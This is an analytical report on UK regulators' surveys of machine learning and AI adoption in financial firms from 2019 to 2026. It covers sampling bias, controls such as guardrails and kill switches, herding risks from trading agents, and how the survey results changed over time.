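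Agents could cause trouble even if they work as intended. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC was concerned that agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, and that money could leave banks or funds faster than anyone could react. For example, if a million savers each have an agent that moves their cash to the best interest rate, a bank whose rate falls slightly behind might lose deposits in an afternoon that it expected to keep for months. Carney's slides at Wiesbaden had linked comparison and switching tools to more volatile deposits, and an agent goes further than those tools because the saver needn't do anything.

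This remains mostly a warning about the future. The FPC thought firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions, and only 2% of firms in an October survey reported using any with broad autonomy. The committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents. Business Quarter also reported that liability and compensation were unresolved for agents' transactions that go wrong, so Proudman's question about responsibility now extends to customers' own software.

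The Bank is running Project Logos with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out whether trading agents herd. The project uses simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. Breeden had said such work could also explore how to write public policy aims into agents' objectives. Simulations can show when herding is possible, but they may not reliably show how often it would happen in real markets, where firms keep their strategies secret.

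In June 2026 Breeden said that trading agents might require regulation beyond existing rules because they could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, also warned of collusion and the loss of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

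One possible control is a kill switch. *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported that the Bank was exploring them for trading by July. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Governor wanted one for AI before regulation arrived. A kill switch could stop a single agent that had gone wrong, but the FSB's experts had warned in 2017 about many firms using them at the same time. Any requirement for trading firms to have kill switches would therefore need to cover when firms may use them and how trading restarts.

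## The survey of machine learning in UK financial firms, October 2019

In March 2019 the Bank of England and the FCA sent a questionnaire about machine learning to banks, insurers, fund managers, lenders and trading firms. Proudman called it the first systematic survey of its kind in financial services, according to Finadium's *BoE official reveals early results of financial AI adoption survey*. The regulators published the results that October in *Machine learning in UK financial services*. Three FCA staff and two Bank staff wrote the report, citing Carney's Toronto slides on the benefits of machine learning.

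Two thirds of the firms that replied to the survey were already using machine learning. The regulators counted only live uses, those that supported business decisions, transactions or dealings with clients. How far the result applies to other firms depends on which firms replied.

### Who replied

The regulators approached 287 firms and received 106 responses. The Bank chose 58 firms to cover every type it regulates, including a few small firms that it considered advanced users, and 47 of them (81%) replied. The FCA chose 229, picking the largest and the fastest-growing firms in each sector, and 63 (28%) replied. These replies add up to 110 rather than 106, probably because four of the Bank's firms had no machine learning to report and sent incomplete responses.

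The sample leaned towards large firms, which tend to have more data and money for machine learning. Firms that did not use it also had little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The regulators acknowledged both problems and said the findings did not represent the whole industry.

The share of firms using machine learning depends heavily on the 181 firms that did not respond. Two thirds of the 106 respondents is about 71 firms. If none of the non-respondents used machine learning, the share among all firms asked was 71 out of 287, or 25%, and if all of them did, it was 252 out of 287, or 88%. Counting the four incomplete responses as non-users lowers the upper limit to 86%. Neither extreme is likely. If the non-respondents used machine learning half as often as the respondents, the share was about 46%.

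In a speech in June, Proudman gave early results for the Bank's firms alone. Of those that replied, 80% used machine learning, which implies that only about half of the FCA's did.

| Firms chosen by | Asked | Replied | Users among those that replied | Possible share among all those asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 58 | 47 | 80% | 65–84% |
| FCA | 229 | 63 | about half | 14–87% |
| Both | 287 | 106 | two thirds | 25–88% |

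The survey is therefore good evidence that most of the banks, insurers and other firms the Bank approached used machine learning in 2019, but weak evidence about other firms. The firms it approached made up a fifth of those asked but more than two fifths of those that replied. Correcting for that alone would lower the headline figure from 67% to just under 60%.

### Uses and controls

Firms most often used machine learning to detect fraud and money laundering, and next most often for customer service and marketing. Some also used it for credit, trading and insurance pricing. The median firm had live applications in two business areas, and 15 firms had more than ten applications each. Of the applications firms reported, 56% were live and the rest were experiments or still in development. The Bank of England report describes the live share as "almost two thirds", though 56% is closer to half.

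In July 2019 Christopher Woolard, an FCA executive director, drew on the same survey but sounded much less impressed than the October report. In *The future of regulation*, a speech on AI and consumers, Woolard (2019) said the use of AI in the firms the FCA regulates was "best described as nascent", as FM magazine's *Delivering AI 'explainability'* reported. He said firms used it largely in the back office and were mostly still exploring customer-facing uses. The October report stressed that many applications had reached "more mature stages of deployment".

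Both descriptions are defensible, because about a third of applications already handled a considerable share of the work in some part of a business and the rest did not. Woolard was also talking about the FCA's firms, and adoption seems to have been lower among those the FCA surveyed than among those the Bank surveyed.

Firms had built 76% of their applications themselves, and outside suppliers had built the other 24%. Only 22% ran in the cloud. These are percentages of applications rather than firms, so a bank with forty applications affects them twenty times as much as a lender with two.

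Of the firms that used machine learning, 57% controlled it through their existing model risk management (the procedures by which a firm tests, approves and monitors its models) or their general risk function. Another 12% were setting up specialist committees. Several firms said their procedures would have to change, partly because some models are hard to explain and a model's results can drift as new data comes in.

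Firms mostly tested models by comparing their outcomes with a benchmark. They used explainability tools in fewer than half of cases. In 40% of cases, a "guardrail" would switch the model off automatically if it produced unwanted results. But these figures come from case studies that the firms supplied after the regulators asked each for two. Firms may well have picked applications they were proud of, in which case controls on a typical application were probably weaker.

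In the survey, 75% of firms did not consider the PRA's or FCA's rules an unjustified barrier. A firm can find a rule obstructive and still accept the reason for it, so the word "unjustified" matters. In its web summary, the Bank of England dropped the word and said that regulation was "not seen as a barrier". In the full report, firms rated regulation a small barrier, well behind old computer systems. Firms that did object complained most often about model risk management.

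### How an insurer sets a price

One of the report's case studies covers insurance pricing. An insurer first estimates what a policy is likely to cost in claims. Many insurers used collections of decision trees, each of which sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether the driver is under 25 and whether the car is parked on the street. The program uses past claims to select the questions, then averages the trees' estimates.

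Some insurers used separate groups of decision trees to predict how often customers claim and how much the claims cost, then combined the results into one price. For example, if the first group predicts a 5% chance of a claim in a year and the second predicts an average cost of £4,000, the expected cost is £200 a year. Other models predict customers' behaviour, such as which extras they will buy, and these predictions can influence their renewal premium.

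In every case, the insurers checked the quality of their data during development to avoid discrimination and overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of past data that won't recur. They also compared the results with those of older, simpler models and kept monitoring the results after launch. Insurers disagreed about whether machine learning had made pricing more complicated. Some said it used much the same information as before, while others pointed to the number of models behind a single price and the speed that price-comparison websites require.

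These checks are sensible, but they apply to one insurer at a time. In more than 70% of the pricing cases, the insurer used data from third parties, such as comparison websites and specialist data companies. Ten insurers might each build their own model but buy the same data on repair costs. If that data understated the cost of repairing one type of electric car, all ten might charge its owners too little. Comparing the new model with an old one would not reveal the mistake if both used the same data.

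### What firms could not know about each other

The same problem limits the whole survey. The five risks that firms considered most important were:

- models that are hard to explain;
- bias in data and algorithms;
- poor results for customers, and the damage to the firm's reputation;
- inadequate controls, testing or governance;
- inaccurate predictions that lead to bad decisions.

All five risks arise inside a single firm. The FSB had warned two years earlier about herding and dependence on the same suppliers, but a firm can't report that its model behaves like its competitors' models if it has never seen them, so the absence of herding from the list isn't evidence that the danger was small. To measure it, the regulators would have had to compare firms directly, perhaps by giving many lenders' models the same thousand imaginary borrowers and counting how often they made the same mistakes.

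The finding that firms built 76% of applications in-house may also overstate their independence. The Bank of England noted that firms often adapted off-the-shelf models, open-source software or code libraries from outside. An adapted model could still count as internal. Firms also used third-party data in 40% of cases.

Some of this sharing is fairly harmless, because two banks can use the same free software to train quite different models on their own customers' data. Sharing data or a pre-trained model is more worrying, because both banks may inherit the same errors. The survey did not distinguish between these kinds of sharing.

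The asset management examples offered some reassurance about trading, because machine learning only made suggestions and a person made the decisions and executed the trades. But other firms used it to estimate short-term prices and to choose where, when and how much to trade. Such choices can do damage even if a person has decided what to sell, as in the flash crash of 2010.

### The public-private forum and the PRA's principles

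The regulators described the survey as research rather than preparation for new rules. Its most direct result was the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, which the Bank and the FCA set up in 2020 to discuss the obstacles to using AI and the challenges it raises. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) describes the forum as a response to one of the survey's main findings, that the authorities and industry needed to talk more. The forum grouped the issues into data, models and governance. These categories are useful to a bank examining its own systems, but like the survey, they mostly leave out how different banks' systems interact.

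The forum has since published its final report, and in May 2025 the regulators created the AI Consortium for similar discussions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) make clear that the consortium members' views are not a guide to future policy.

The PRA's principles on model risk management, issued in May 2023, have more force because supervisors can ask a bank how it meets them. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent testing, and limiting the damage when a model performs badly. They apply to all kinds of models, not only AI. They address the area of regulation that firms had complained about most, though the 2019 survey was not their only cause.

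The principles apply only to banks, not to the insurers in the case study or the many lenders and fund managers that only the FCA supervises. Banks are still working out how to apply them. In late 2025 the PRA and chief risk officers discussed this, including how to handle explainability and data quality, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). At separate meetings, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI.

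The latest survey of firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the firms that completed the survey in full had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

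### The surveys of 2022, 2024 and 2026

The regulators hoped to repeat the survey in 2020 but did not do so until 2022. It now takes place every two years. The questions and the firms have changed so much that the results do not form a consistent series.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 106 of 287 | 71 of 168 | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Subject | Machine learning | Machine learning | AI | AI, including agents |
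| Firms using it | 67% | 58% (first reported as 72% "using or developing") | 75% | 86% |
| Share from third parties | 24% | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Highest level of autonomy | Not measured | Not measured | 2% of uses fully autonomous | 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents |

Reported adoption of machine learning fell from 67% of responding firms in 2019 to 58% in 2022, counting only firms that were already using it. The Bank of England had concluded in 2022 that use was still increasing, after comparing the 67% with a figure of 72% that included firms still developing machine learning. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) later split the 72% into 58% that were using machine learning and 14% that planned to.

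Few firms are likely to have given up on the technology. The 2022 survey went to a different set of firms, including 17 that were still applying for permission to take deposits. Because 97 firms did not reply, the true share among those asked could have been anywhere from 24% to 82%, so the survey does not show whether the share rose or fell.

The regulators also changed the question about maturity and gave firms different categories to choose from in 2022, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2019. In 2019, 56% of applications were live, including those used in only a small part of a business. In 2022, 79% were either in use across a considerable share of a business area or critical to it. Some of the difference probably reflects progress.

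In 2024 the regulators switched from machine learning to the broader term AI. Berchem (2026) explained in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, while the 2026 survey was open, that it was voluntary and that all firms were encouraged to take part. An open invitation produces no meaningful response rate, so nobody can calculate a range like the one for 2019. The regulators warned that the 86% is not directly comparable with earlier results. A real increase since 2022 is still very plausible, given the spread of generative AI, which accounted for 56% of the systems firms reported in 2026.

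The share of systems from outside suppliers fell between 2019 and 2022, then more than doubled by 2026. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, it rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, DIGIT reported. Differences between the samples could explain part of the increase, but in-house development no longer dominates as it did in 2019. The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms named.

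Dependence on suppliers also makes explainability harder. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank of England attributed this largely to models from third parties. Yet 81% of the firms using AI had some method for explaining its outputs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2019 survey, in which explainability tools featured in fewer than half of cases, because a firm counts towards the 81% even if it explains only one of its models.

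The 2024 survey was also the first to ask about risks to the whole financial system. Firms ranked cyber attacks first, followed by dependence on critical suppliers and then common data or models. By 2026, 57% rated the current risk of large-scale cyber attacks involving AI as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. These answers show what worries firms but do not measure how similar their models are, so the main gap in the 2019 survey remains.

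The 2% figures on autonomy for 2024 and 2026 measure different things, so they are not evidence that nothing changed. The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses, and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. Since 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents, the 2026 figure represents about two firms.

According to DIGIT, 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents of some kind. Nearly half (46%) had agents that could act within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the following year. The regulators had found in 2019 that machine learning mostly supported decisions made by people, and in 2026 the same was true of agents, at least in the firms that chose to answer.
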